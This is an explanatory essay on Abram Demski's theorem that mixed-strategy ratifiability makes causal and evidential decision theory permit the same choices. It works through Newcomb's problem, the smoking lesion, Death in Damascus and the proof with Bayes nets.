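# Abram Demski's "Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT"

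## Causal and evidential decision theory, and the idea of a ratifiable choice

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both say that a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about how to calculate it. In 2017 Abram Demski published a short theorem, "Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT", showing that the two theories permit the same choices if an agent already knows the probability with which it will take each of its actions, and nothing except those probabilities influences which action it takes.

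Demski posted the theorem on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a discussion site for research on the mathematics of rational agents, and cross-posted it to LessWrong. The post probably appeared in the second half of October 2017. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit with a long interest in decision theory, is dated 16 October and lists an earlier post of Demski's but not this one. MIRI's *November 2017 Newsletter* (2017), published on 3 November, lists it as new. The post is the fifth of thirteen in Demski's sequence *CDT=EDT?*. According to the sequence's introduction, the project began in mid-2017, when Demski reviewed the usual reasons for thinking that decision theory needs causality and found grounds to reject all of them.

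### Two ways to rate an action

Write A for the action, a for one of the options, and U for the utility of the outcome. EDT rates an option by the utility the agent would expect on learning that it takes that option:

E(U | A=a)

CDT rates it by the utility the agent would expect if something set the action to a from outside:

E(U | do(A=a))

Here "do" marks an intervention, which sets A to the value a without changing A's causes. The two numbers are the same in most everyday choices, but they differ when an action is a sign of something it does not cause.

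The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. The night before, a reliable predictor studied the agent's brain. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty if the predictor expected the agent to take both.

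EDT recommends taking one box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. If the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000, as Wolfgang Schwarz calculates in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and, whatever they are, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking one.

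Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether to take one box or both. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves a millionaire. Two-boxers reply that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but buying a more expensive ticket does not make anyone rich. On their view, the one-boxers did well because the predictor had given them better boxes to choose from. Two-boxers also imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. Whether it is empty or full, the friend will advise taking both boxes, because that adds a thousand dollars. An agent who knows in advance what a better-informed adviser would recommend seems to have no reason to do the opposite.

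The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure when the other prisoner resembles the agent. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, two prisoners can each confess or stay silent. Each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight years. Confessing saves three years if the partner confesses and one year if the partner stays silent, so CDT recommends confessing whoever the partner is. If the partner is a copy of the agent, almost certain to decide the same way, EDT in effect compares one year with five and recommends silence. EDT still recommends silence if the partner matches the agent's choice only 80 per cent of the time, because the expected sentence is 2.4 years given silence and 4 years given confession.

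### One Bayes net for both theories

Demski complains that people arguing over such cases often give the two theories different problems. It is easy to give CDT a causal diagram and EDT a table of probabilities without checking whether the diagram could have produced the table. The remedy is to write the problem as a single Bayes net and apply each theory to the parts it uses.

A Bayes net consists of variables joined by arrows, without loops. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing into it, and the net gives the probability of each value of a variable given the values of its parents. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the joint distribution, which is the probability of every combination of values the variables could take. EDT needs only the joint distribution. CDT also treats the arrows as causal, and it models an intervention on a variable A by deleting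 the arrows that point into A, fixing A's value, and leaving the rest of the net unchanged.

A simple net for Newcomb's problem has a variable for the agent's disposition the night before. Arrows run from the disposition to the action and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box. The contents and the action together fix the payoff. When EDT conditions on one-boxing, it updates the probabilities of the disposition, and therefore those of the prediction and the box's contents. CDT first cuts the arrow from disposition to action, so the choice of action leaves those probabilities unchanged.

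The same point holds for any net. Let Z stand for the parents of A, and z for a value they might have. Then:

E(U | A=a) = Σ P(z | a) · E(U | a, z)

E(U | do(A=a)) = Σ P(z) · E(U | a, z)

with both sums running over the values of z. The only difference is the weight on each z. EDT uses the probability of z in the light of the action, and CDT uses the probability of z without that evidence. If the agent has already observed the parents, a single value of z has probability 1 in both lines, and the two results are equal. So any case in which CDT and EDT disagree must have an unobserved parent of the action somewhere in it.

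Candidates are easy to find. An agent's observations influence its action, but the agent has by definition observed them. To get the textbook verdicts, people commonly add a further node for the output of the agent's abstract algorithm, the computation run by the agent and by any copy or simulation of it. This node is a parent of the agent's action and of the copy's action, or of the prediction, which lets EDT cooperate with the copy and take one box.

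The effect of learning such a parent's value is called screening off. One variable screens off a second from a third if, once the first is known, the second carries no further information about the third. In the Newcomb net, the disposition screens off the action from the prediction, so anyone who knew the disposition exactly would learn nothing more about the prediction by watching the agent choose. Together, a variable's parents always screen it off from everything that is not downstream of it. Demski's question is then how much an agent has to know about itself before the screening-off takes effect, which an old defence of EDT had already partly answered.

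### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, so smokers get cancer more often even though smoking does not cause it. Should someone who believes this smoke if they would enjoy it?

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for a version with a gene in place of the lesion. Smoking without cancer is worth 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9, and abstaining with cancer −10. CDT recommends smoking because it is worth one unit more whether or not the agent has cancer. But if the probability of cancer is 0.8 given that the agent smokes and 0.2 given that it abstains, the evidential value of smoking is −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7, and that of abstaining is −10 × 0.2 = −2. EDT therefore recommends giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news, which many people take as a refutation of EDT.

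Evidentialists reply with the tickle defence, which says that the gene leads people to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, and that an agent can notice its own desires. Once the agent has felt the craving (the "tickle"), smoking gives it no further evidence about whether it will get cancer. The probability of cancer given the craving, q, is therefore the same whether or not the agent smokes, so smoking is worth 1 − 10q and abstaining is worth −10q. Smoking is better by one unit for every value of q, so EDT agrees with CDT.

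In the net, the desire lies on the path between the gene and the action, so knowing the desire screens the action off from the gene. This defence works only if people can detect the gene's influence by introspection. If the gene also pushed them towards cigarettes by some route they could not feel, smoking would still be evidence of cancer, even for someone who had taken full account of the craving. Demski separately objects that the example is ill-posed. Agents who follow EDT do not smoke in it, whether or not they have the lesion, so the correlation between lesion and smoking that the story assumes does not exist among them.

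### Jeffrey's repair and Skyrms's reading of it

Ratifiability also began as an attempt to fix how EDT handles cases like these. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement of the evidential theory. Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the theory sometimes picked the wrong act. In the second edition (1983), he added the requirement that an agent pick the option that looks best from the standpoint of "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen" (quoted in Halpern 2018, *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*). Jeffrey called such an act ratifiable.

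The book left the notion without a precise definition. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, worked with one that philosophers and economists were already using. Let k range over the states of the world that the agent's act cannot influence. An act a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

Σ P(k | a) · U(a, k) ≥ Σ P(k | a) · U(b, k)

Both sides use the probabilities that the agent would have on learning that it does a. So the test first takes into account the evidence from the choice, as EDT would, and then compares the options causally using those probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who learns that it will take one box becomes confident that the million is there. Taking both boxes then looks better by $1,000, so one-boxing fails the test. An agent who learns that it will take both boxes expects the opaque box to be empty, and two-boxing still looks better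 by $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable choice, as Jeffrey wanted.

Skyrms separated two claims that are easy to run together. One is that pursuing a ratifiable act cannot lead an agent to something CDT would condemn at the moment of acting, and with modest assumptions about how beliefs change during deliberation, Skyrms proved it. The other is that CDT and EDT must come to agree by the time the agent acts. That one has a counterexample, the Nice Demon. A demon who never errs predicts which of two acts the agent will perform and arranges for it to pay, 1 for the first act and 2 for the second, with nothing for a mismatch. The agent starts out nine-tenths sure that it will do the first. On the evidential reckoning the second act is worth more from start to finish, 2 against 1. But if deliberation ends with the first act, the demon has certainly foreseen it, a switch would earn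 nothing, and CDT tells the agent to stay put. Both acts are ratifiable, and the theories still disagree. (A demon that can foresee even a random choice is something Demski's assumptions exclude.)

Skyrms also noticed how much self-knowledge matters in Newcomb's problem. An agent who knows that it will maximize causal expected utility knows that it will take both boxes, so it gives one-boxing probability zero. The expected utility given one-boxing is then undefined, and EDT cannot be said to recommend anything different from CDT. Demski reaches a similar result but keeps every action's probability above zero, so EDT still has expected utilities to compare.

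### Why the choice may have to be mixed

Some problems have no ratifiable act among the pure options. Matching pennies is the simplest example. The agent and an opponent each show heads or tails, and the agent wins a point if the coins differ and loses one if they match. Suppose the opponent predicts the agent correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the agent learns that it will show heads, it expects the opponent to show heads with probability 0.8, so heads is worth −0.6 and tails +0.6, and it should switch to tails. If it learns that it will show tails, it should switch to heads for the same reason.

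A mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to the available actions, offers a way out of the loop. Suppose the opponent can predict which action the agent leans toward but not the outcome of its randomization. An agent that plays heads with probability 0.6 then expects the opponent to play heads with probability 0.56, so tails looks better. If the agent plays heads with probability 0.5, the opponent is equally likely to play either side and both actions have an expected value of zero, so knowing its own strategy gives the agent no reason to change it.

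Harper (1986) made the general case in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, using the example of Death in Damascus. A man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has already gone to wait for him in one of the two. Meeting Death is worth −100 and escaping 0. Once the man settles on either city, he expects Death to be there and prefers the other. Randomizing evenly has an expected utility of −50 whatever Death does, and Harper argued that needing to randomize here is no more of a defect than it is in ordinary zero-sum games, where mixed solutions are routine. The man doesn't need a physical coin, because he becomes a chance device himself if he reasons his way back to even odds every time he leans toward one city. The argument depends on Harper's explicit assumption that Death can foresee which mixed strategy the man adopts but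 not how the randomization comes out. Demski's theorem needs an assumption of the same kind.

Harper holds that only ratifiable options are admissible and that a problem without one is pathological. Halpern, who proved conditions under which a ratifiable option exists, does not think that agents must always choose one. He sides with James Joyce, who argues in his 2012 paper "Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory" that an agent should take the act CDT rates best, and that this was the right choice even if the agent then regrets it. Demski instead took from Joyce a distinction between what CDT requires an agent to believe and what it requires the agent to do. The equilibrium is in the beliefs, so an agent in matching pennies must come to assign even odds to its own action, but may then show either side. On this picture, the agent decides by forming those beliefs, and the action is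 whatever results from them. Demski had reached the ratifiability condition independently, while trying to combine the strengths of CDT and EDT, and only afterwards recognized it as Jeffrey's.

### What Demski adds to the tickle defence

Demski describes the proofs as just versions of the tickle defence and does not present the theorem as new to philosophers. The proofs replace the felt craving with the agent's knowledge of its mixed strategy, which makes the argument more general. The agent need not know about lesions or where its inclinations come from, as long as it knows how likely it is to take each action and everything that influences the action works through those probabilities.

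Philosophers who know the defence still distinguish the two theories, because they want a theory of rational choice to cover agents whose introspection fails. Demski gives a good example earlier in the sequence. Half of a population of robots like smoking, at +10, and the other half mildly dislike the expense, at −1. All of them value being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The robots use their utility functions to choose but cannot inspect them, so none knows which kind it is. A smoke-lover that follows EDT treats smoking as a sign that it is on the list, and smokes barely more often than the other robots do. A smoke-lover that follows CDT smokes, because the list is already written. Demski admits that this is a bad way to build a robot, but thinks it is a fair model of one way people are ignorant of their own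 values.

Agents built on logical inductors also provided evidence from the other direction. Logical inductors are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about their own behaviour. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an EDT agent of this kind that learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful agent trying to imitate it, because its occasional random defections lead to better outcomes and the opponent cannot predict them. Just before writing the theorem, Demski had compared the causal and evidential versions of these agents, found them hard to tell apart and even harder to analyse, and turned to Bayes nets because they were easier.

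## The theorem, its proof and a worked Newcomb problem

Demski's theorem is about an agent that chooses a mixed strategy (the decision node D) and then draws its action (the action node A) from it.

### What the theorem assumes

Both theories work from the same Bayes net, so any disagreement has to come from the theories themselves.

The maximization rule doesn't tell the agent which strategy to use. It only rules some out. For EDT the rule is

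P(A=a) > ε only if a maximizes E(U | A=a)

and for CDT it is the same with E(U | do(A=a)), where ε is a small positive number. The exploration floor adds that every action gets a probability of at least ε. So an action that falls short of the best gets exactly ε. If there are n actions and one is strictly best, that one gets 1 − (n − 1)ε. If several tie for best, the agent may divide the remaining probability among them as it likes.

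Only EDT needs the floor, since E(U | A=a) is undefined when a has probability zero. CDT can calculate the effect of an intervention from the net alone. Applying the floor to both keeps the comparison fair, because otherwise a CDT agent could give inferior actions probability zero and an EDT agent could not.

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) need a similar condition for an agent that is part of the environment it models. They require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, even though the agent's policy is deterministic, and they accept this mismatch. Demski's agent actually randomizes, so its beliefs about its own action can be accurate. But Demski suspected there was a nicer version of the theorem that only requires the agent to stay somewhat uncertain about what it will do.

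Ratifiability is the assumption that the agent knows D when it rates its actions. A strategy d is consistent if the maximization rule permits d when applied by an agent that knows D=d. Demski suggests that an agent might know D because it can read its own source code or knows from experience how it behaves in such situations. Its decision procedure might also search explicitly for a consistent strategy.

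Implementability is the assumption that D is the only direct parent of A, so nothing can influence A except through D. Other things can still correlate with the action, since the agent's character may influence the act through D, and other things may depend on the act once it happens. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that an introspective agent might find noise in its actions that D does not account for. Such noise is harmless if it is connected to nothing else, because the agent can include it in the probabilities, but not if it correlates with the contents of a box.

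An example in Plommer's *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015) shows why. An animal shelter is about to send you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs with equal probability. A friend offers you a $100 bet on Tim's species, but you must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. Each bet would be fair by itself, and Tom's species is as unpredictable to you as a coin toss. You are still certain to lose, because Tom's species determines both which bet you make and whether it wins. A mixed strategy fails in the same way if its lottery is correlated with the state of the world, as it is when a predictor can foresee the act itself and not just the probabilities.

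### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 states that, under these assumptions, the consistent mixed strategies are the same for CDT and EDT.

Demski proves the theorem in two sentences. D screens off A from any unobserved parents of D, so the CDT and EDT expected-utility calculations become the same. The remaining constraints were already the same.

EDT and CDT can rate an action differently only if evidence travels from A back to its causes and from there to something that affects U. Any such route must start along an arrow pointing into A, and the only one comes from D. From D the route may go up to one of D's causes or down to another of its effects. Knowing a node's value blocks any route through it unless both of the route's arrows at that node point into it. The arrow from D to A points out of D, so knowing D blocks every such route, which establishes the screening-off.

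*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws Newcomb's problem with a similar node for the agent's decision rule above its action. The path from the action back to the prediction runs through this node. If both boxes are transparent, the agent can see what the predictor did. This blocks the path near the prediction, so EDT takes both boxes, as CDT does. Demski's agent blocks the same path near the action by knowing its own strategy.

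The algebra is short. Everitt and colleagues define an intervention on a variable, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as deleting that variable's factor from the product that gives the joint probability. By implementability, the factor for A is P(a | d). Let v be a complete assignment of values to the variables, with A=a and D=d. Then:

P(v | do(A=a)) = P(v) / P(a | d)

To condition on D=d as well, divide by the probability of d after the intervention. This is still P(d), because D lies upstream of A and the intervention leaves it alone. So:

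P(v | do(A=a), D=d) = P(v) / (P(a | d) · P(d)) = P(v) / P(a, d) = P(v | A=a, D=d)

The two distributions are identical, and averaging U over them gives

E(U | do(A=a), D=d) = E(U | A=a, D=d)

So for any known d, each action has the same rating under CDT as under EDT. The same actions are therefore best under both theories, and the maximization rule permits d under one exactly when it permits d under the other.

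The floor guarantees that P(a | d) is never zero, so the division is defined. Without implementability, the proof fails at the first line. If A had a second parent z, its factor would be P(a | d, z), which can vary with z and so would not cancel. The agent can condition on D=d only because of ratifiability.

### Newcomb's problem with two hidden types

Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem is one of two types, with equal probability. Type 1 takes one box with probability 0.99 and type 2 with probability 0.01. The predictor can tell the types apart but can't foresee the outcome of the agent's lottery, so it makes its own independent draw from the type's probabilities, predicting one-boxing for a type 1 agent 99 per cent of the time. In the net, arrows run from the type to D and from D to A. Other arrows run from the type to the prediction and from the prediction to the contents of the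 opaque box.

First take an agent that doesn't know its strategy. If it takes one box, it is type 1 with probability 0.99, so the million is there with probability

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802

and EDT values one-boxing at $980,200. If it takes both boxes, the probability of the million is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198, and two-boxing is worth $19,800 + $1,000 = $20,800. CDT leaves the types at even odds, and with them the million, so it values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. This is the usual disagreement, with a predictor that is right about 98 per cent of the time.

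Once the agent knows D, the probability that the million is there is the same whichever action the lottery produces. It is 0.99 if the agent has type 1's strategy and 0.01 if it has type 2's.

| What the agent knows | Theory | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither its type nor D | EDT | $980,200 | $20,800 |
| Neither its type nor D | CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| D is type 1's strategy | Both | $990,000 | $991,000 |
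| D is type 2's strategy | Both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Once D is known, two-boxing is better by $1,000 under both theories, whatever D is. One-boxing is therefore never the best action. If ε is 0.01, the maximization rule limits the probability of one-boxing to at most 0.01, and the floor requires it to be at least 0.01. The only consistent strategy is therefore to take both boxes 99 per cent of the time, as type 2 does. Type 1's strategy fails the test because it puts a probability of 0.99 on one-boxing, which the agent itself rates as worse.

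In this example, an agent that knows D also knows its type, but the theorem doesn't depend on that. We could add a type 3 that has the same strategy as type 2 but is always mistaken for a one-boxer by the predictor. If types 2 and 3 are equally common, an agent that knows it has this strategy can't tell which of the two it is. It assigns the million a probability of (0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.505, and its action still provides no further evidence. One-boxing is worth $505,000 and two-boxing $506,000.

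The statistician Radford Neal (2026) uses a very similar case to make a different point in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can identify the two groups perfectly. It predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, and is right 80 per cent of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the million is there, and so knows that the prediction will be right if the lottery yields one box and wrong if it yields two.

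Neal concludes that this is no longer a standard Newcomb problem. The standard problem requires that nothing the participant knows changes the predictor's accuracy conditional on either choice. The two-type example breaks this condition too. An agent that knows it is type 1 thinks the prediction is right with probability 0.99 if it takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both, although the overall accuracy is still 0.9802.

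So an evidentialist who favours one-boxing has a reasonable reply to Demski. The theorem shows that the action isn't good evidence about the prediction for an agent with enough self-knowledge, not that EDT two-boxes when the action is good evidence. Demski would hardly object, since the claim was always about such agents, but the distinction matters for how people interpret "EDT two-boxes in Newcomb's problem". Neal also points out that if every participant were perfectly rational, they would all choose alike and predicting them would be trivial. Similarly, any agent that satisfies the assumptions here has type 2's strategy, so type 1 can only consist of agents that break the rule.

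### The same set of strategies, but perhaps different choices

The two-type problem has only one consistent strategy, so CDT and EDT agents must both use it. Other problems have several, and the theorem doesn't determine which one an agent will use.

In a variant of the Nice Demon problem, the payoffs are still 1 and 2, but the demon can foresee only the agent's probabilities. It rewards only the more likely act, or the first if the two are equally likely. With ε = 0.01, an agent that knows it will do the first act 99 per cent of the time expects 1 from that act and nothing from the second. If it knows it will do the second act 99 per cent of the time, it expects 2 from that act and nothing from the first. Both strategies are therefore consistent, and both CDT and EDT permit them. A CDT agent could end up with the first strategy and an EDT agent with the second, which earns about twice as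 much, without contradicting Theorem 1.

Demski compares the consistent strategies to equilibria in game theory, and the comparison is especially apt when the agent has to mix. In Plommer's game-show problem, a contestant may open one of two boxes, one of which holds $100. Opening the left box earns an extra $10. The host foresees the probability p that the contestant gives to the left box. The host puts the money in the right box if p is above 11/20 and in the left box if p is below 11/20. If p is exactly 11/20, the host randomizes, putting the money in the left box with probability 9/20. Each box then has an expected value of $55. The maximization rule would therefore allow any split between them, but only opening the left box with probability 11/20 agrees with the belief that produced the tie. Plommer derives this strategy for CDT, and by Theorem 1 it is also the only consistent strategy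 for EDT.

This example also shows why leaving ties open is awkward. An agent built to always favour the left box when the two are equally good has no consistent strategy. If it expects to play 11/20, it will lean heavily left, but if it expects to lean heavily left, it will prefer the right. Demski acknowledges the problem. The theorem starts from loosely specified decision procedures and implies that they must break ties in whatever way makes the agent's beliefs about itself true. Someone who starts with a fully specified procedure could treat this as an argument against ratifiability. That worry led Demski to write a second version of the argument, for fixed procedures that respond continuously to the agent's beliefs.

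### Should the agent compare strategies instead?

Demski's definitions are odd in one respect, which is that the agent supposedly chooses a mixed strategy but the maximization rule compares actions. It would seem more natural to calculate the expected utility of each strategy and pick the best.

In the two-type problem this brings the disagreement back. Let p be the probability that a strategy gives to one-boxing. For EDT, learning that the agent has the strategy reveals its type, so the million is there with probability p and the strategy is worth

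1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

CDT sets D by intervention, which cuts the arrow from the type to D. The types stay at even odds, and the strategy is worth

500,000 + 1,000(1 − p)

EDT therefore assigns an expected value of $990,010 to type 1's strategy (p = 0.99) and $10,990 to type 2's (p = 0.01). CDT assigns them $500,010 and $500,990. EDT now recommends being the one-boxing type, and CDT the two-boxing type. Neal mentions a version by Scott Aaronson in which any p is available and the predictor fills the box with the same probability p. In that version, EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT p = 0.

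Everitt and colleagues draw a related distinction between two ways of extending EDT to agents that act repeatedly. One uses only the next action as evidence, and the other uses the agent's whole future policy. In their setting the two coincide when only one decision is left, because a deterministic policy for a single step is an action. If the agent can use mixed strategies, the two differ even for a single choice.

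Demski concedes that comparing strategies would invalidate the theorem, but argues that ratifiability rules out such comparisons. An agent that knows D=d gives every other strategy d′ probability zero, so E(U | D=d′) is undefined and EDT can't compare d′ with d. The exploration floor keeps the agent uncertain about A but not about D, so these expectations remain undefined. In a footnote to the LessWrong version, Demski later called this reasoning "much too fast".

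That seems right. The reply shows that an EDT agent can't compare strategies while it knows its own, which could equally be a reason to drop the assumption that it knows its strategy. A CDT agent doesn't have this difficulty, since it can intervene on D however improbable the new value is. The trick that worked for actions would also work for strategies. Suppose the agent draws its strategy from a further lottery that it knows, that gives every strategy a positive probability, and that alone determines which strategy comes out. The proof then works with D in place of A, and the two theories agree about strategies. But one can then ask why the agent shouldn't be choosing among these further lotteries.

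Whether CDT and EDT disagree about strategies also depends on how the predictor works. In the graph that MacDermott and colleagues use for Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the agent's decision rule. Intervening on the rule changes the prediction, so even a causal agent takes one box if it chooses among rules. If the predictor in the two-type problem likewise reads D instead of the type, CDT's values for the two strategies become $990,010 and $10,990, the same as EDT's. The theories still disagree in MacDermott and colleagues' causal graph of a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with the same source code. The code is a common cause of both agents' rules, just as the type is a common cause of D and the prediction in the original two-type problem. A causal agent that chooses a rule defects, because changing its own rule doesn't change its twin's, while an evidential agent cooperates.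 Theorem 1 holds for both versions of the two-type problem, because D separates the action from the prediction in each, and an agent that compares actions while knowing D takes both boxes.

The LessWrong reader who raised the point about noise had a more basic complaint about D. An ordinary EDT agent considers its options and outputs the best one. If it knows enough about itself to include D in its model, then supposing that it takes some action gives it a lot of information about D, and therefore about whatever caused D, and the result is ordinary EDT again. The reader said Demski's version seemed to involve "setting it but not conditioning on it".

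Suppose an agent will take both boxes 99 per cent of the time, and asks what it should infer if it takes one. The reader's agent is still working out its strategy, so it treats one-boxing as a sign that it was type 1 all along and expects $980,200. Demski's agent already knows its strategy, so it treats one-boxing as the one-in-a-hundred accident that the strategy allows for and expects $10,000. Demski's agent is still following EDT, which tells agents to condition on everything they know. But the reader is right that the difference comes entirely from this self-knowledge, which an agent in the middle of deciding may not have yet.

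## Weaker assumptions and a betting argument for the same equality

Few agents know exactly how likely they are to take a given action, so Demski's second version of the argument allows the agent to be slightly wrong about its own strategy. This version also answers the complaint about ties, because it starts from decision procedures that already specify what to do when two actions are nearly equal.

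### Knowing the strategy only approximately

In this version, a selection function turns the agent's beliefs into a mixed strategy. The function must be continuous, so a small change in beliefs changes the strategy only slightly. It must also pick the best action whenever the expected utilities are defined and that action leads by more than some small margin. When the lead is smaller, it can shift gradually from one action to another. EDT and CDT each get such a function, and implementability still holds.

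Let d* be the strategy the agent will in fact use, and d(a) the probability that a strategy d gives to action a. Approximate ratifiability means that the agent considers a strategy d possible only if

|ln d(a) − ln d*(a)| ≤ δ for every action a

The logarithms are there because the strength of evidence depends on ratios of probabilities. Suppose an agent can't tell whether it takes one box with probability 0.001 or 0.01. These probabilities differ by only 0.009, but one-boxing is ten times as likely under the second strategy, so an agent that takes one box learns a lot about which strategy it had. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.509 also differ by 0.009, but their ratio is only 1.018, so the agent would learn very little.

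Demski argues that the gap between the two theories' expected utilities shrinks to nothing as δ does, but gives no figure. A crude bound is easy to derive. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and M. By implementability,

E(U | do(A=a)) = Σ P(d) · E(U | a, d)

E(U | A=a) = Σ P(d | a) · E(U | a, d)

with both sums running over the strategies the agent considers possible. Bayes' rule gives P(d | a) = P(d) · d(a) / P(a), where P(a) is the average of d(a) over those strategies. Both d(a) and the average lie within a factor of e^δ of d*(a), so learning the action multiplies the probability of any strategy by at most e^(2δ). The total probability that moves from some strategies to others is then at most e^(2δ) − 1, and moving it can change the expected utility by at most M per unit:

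|E(U | A=a) − E(U | do(A=a))| ≤ M(e^(2δ) − 1)

In Newcomb's problem M is $1,001,000, and CDT values two-boxing $1,000 more than one-boxing. The error can go in opposite directions for the two actions, so 2M(e^(2δ) − 1) must be less than $1,000 for the bound to guarantee that EDT also favors two-boxing. That requires δ below about 0.00025, which would take far more precise self-knowledge than anyone has.

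The worst case is much worse than the typical one, though. Suppose an EDT agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability, and the agent thinks p is equally likely to be 0.49 or 0.51. The agent then values one-boxing at $500,200 and two-boxing at $500,800, so it still takes both boxes, although δ is about 0.04. If the two possibilities are instead 0.48 and 0.52, the values become $500,800 and $500,200, and the agent takes one box. So in this example the agent needs to know its own probability to within a percentage point or two, which is demanding but not absurd.

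### Beliefs in place of a lottery

Demski's LessWrong version has a third case, which drops randomization. Most agents act without first choosing probabilities and then rolling dice, and those that do roll dice would have to trust them enormously for implementability to hold. The assumption might also add hidden causal reasoning to EDT. So Demski lets D stand for the agent's beliefs about what it will do, and has the action follow from D with certainty.

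Something like a mixed strategy can still appear, as it did for Harper's man in Damascus. In Demski's example, Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors and predict each other fairly well. If Alice settles on rock, she expects Bob to play paper, so she switches to scissors, and so on until time runs out. Her beliefs about her own move therefore stay spread across the options, even though she never randomizes. Her self-knowledge has to be approximate, because requiring perfect accuracy could keep her switching forever.

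The bound above doesn't apply here. An agent may play rock with certainty in one state of belief and scissors with certainty in a close neighbouring state, so its action can reveal exactly which state it was in. Demski therefore adds the condition that the relation between D and its parents is continuous. Neighbouring states of belief then carry nearly the same information about whatever produced them, so it hardly matters which one the agent was in.

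A jump would spoil this result. Suppose two types of agent play matching pennies against an opponent who knows their types. One type always expects to show heads with probability 0.499 and then shows heads. The other always expects to show heads with probability 0.501 and then shows tails. However small the gap between these probabilities, the action still reveals the agent's type, and therefore the opponent's move. EDT would count that as evidence, but CDT would not.

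### Actions with probability zero

If an agent's beliefs fix its action, then the actions it is sure not to take have probability zero, and their expected utility under EDT is undefined. Demski used continuity to deal with this problem in the second case and left it to the reader in the third.

Continuity isn't quite enough in the second case either. Suppose an agent using EDT can pick up a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and assigns a tiny probability t to taking the $10. It takes the $10 if it believes that taking the $10 pays $10, and takes the $5 if it believes that taking the $10 pays nothing. As t goes to zero, both sets of beliefs approach the same one, in which the agent is certain to take the $5. A selection function that follows EDT would have to jump at that point, so it can't be continuous over all possible beliefs. It can be continuous over the beliefs that a single Bayes net allows,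 because the net fixes what each action leads to, however rare the action is.

An agent choosing between the two bills can also get stuck taking the $5. If it is certain it will take the $5, it may believe anything about the $10, including that it is worthless. An agent that believes this takes the $5, so its certainty was correct. But the decision theory researcher Jessica Taylor noticed in 2018 that this equilibrium is extremely fragile. Once the agent gives any probability at all to taking the $10, its conditional expectation is correct and it takes the $10.

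Taylor built this into a version of EDT that relies on a conditional oracle, an idealized device that reports whether the probability of one event given another is above or below some number. The agents in the world consult the same oracle that makes predictions about them. Taylor allows only oracles that are limits of a sequence of oracles in which every possible set of answers has positive probability. The oracles in the sequence give the right answer about the $10 bill, and so does their limit. Taylor proved that the agent then always takes the $10, with no forced exploration. Game theorists use a similar idea, trembling-hand equilibrium, which requires a strategy to make sense when everyone has a tiny chance of making a mistake.

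Demski borrowed this to remove the exploration floor from Theorem 1. The theorem holds when every action has positive probability, so if we define the expected utility of a zero-probability action as a limit of its expected utilities in such cases, CDT and EDT agree on that action too.

Taking limits ensures that these expectations exist, but they aren't always sensible. Taylor found a case where an agent with three actions splits its decision between two sub-agents. The first can take a payoff of 0 or pass control to the second, which can choose 1/2 or 1. There is a stable equilibrium in which the second chooses 1/2, because along the sequence the first is more likely to take 0 when the second would choose 1. The probability that the first takes 0 vanishes in the limit, but the agent still gets 1/2 instead of 1.

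### Does a consistent strategy always exist?

Demski acknowledged in 2018 that the original post did not include a proof that a consistent strategy always exists. If no such strategy existed, Theorem 1 would be only vacuously true.

Sometimes CDT and EDT permit the same strategies only because both permit none. In matching pennies, suppose the opponent reads the agent's strategy and shows heads exactly when the agent's probability of heads is at least 0.5. If the agent knows that its probability of heads is 0.5 or more, it knows that the opponent will show heads, so tails is better and the maximization rule lowers the probability of heads to ε. If the agent knows that the probability is below 0.5, it knows that the opponent will show tails, and the rule raises the probability to 1 − ε. No strategy therefore survives under either theory.

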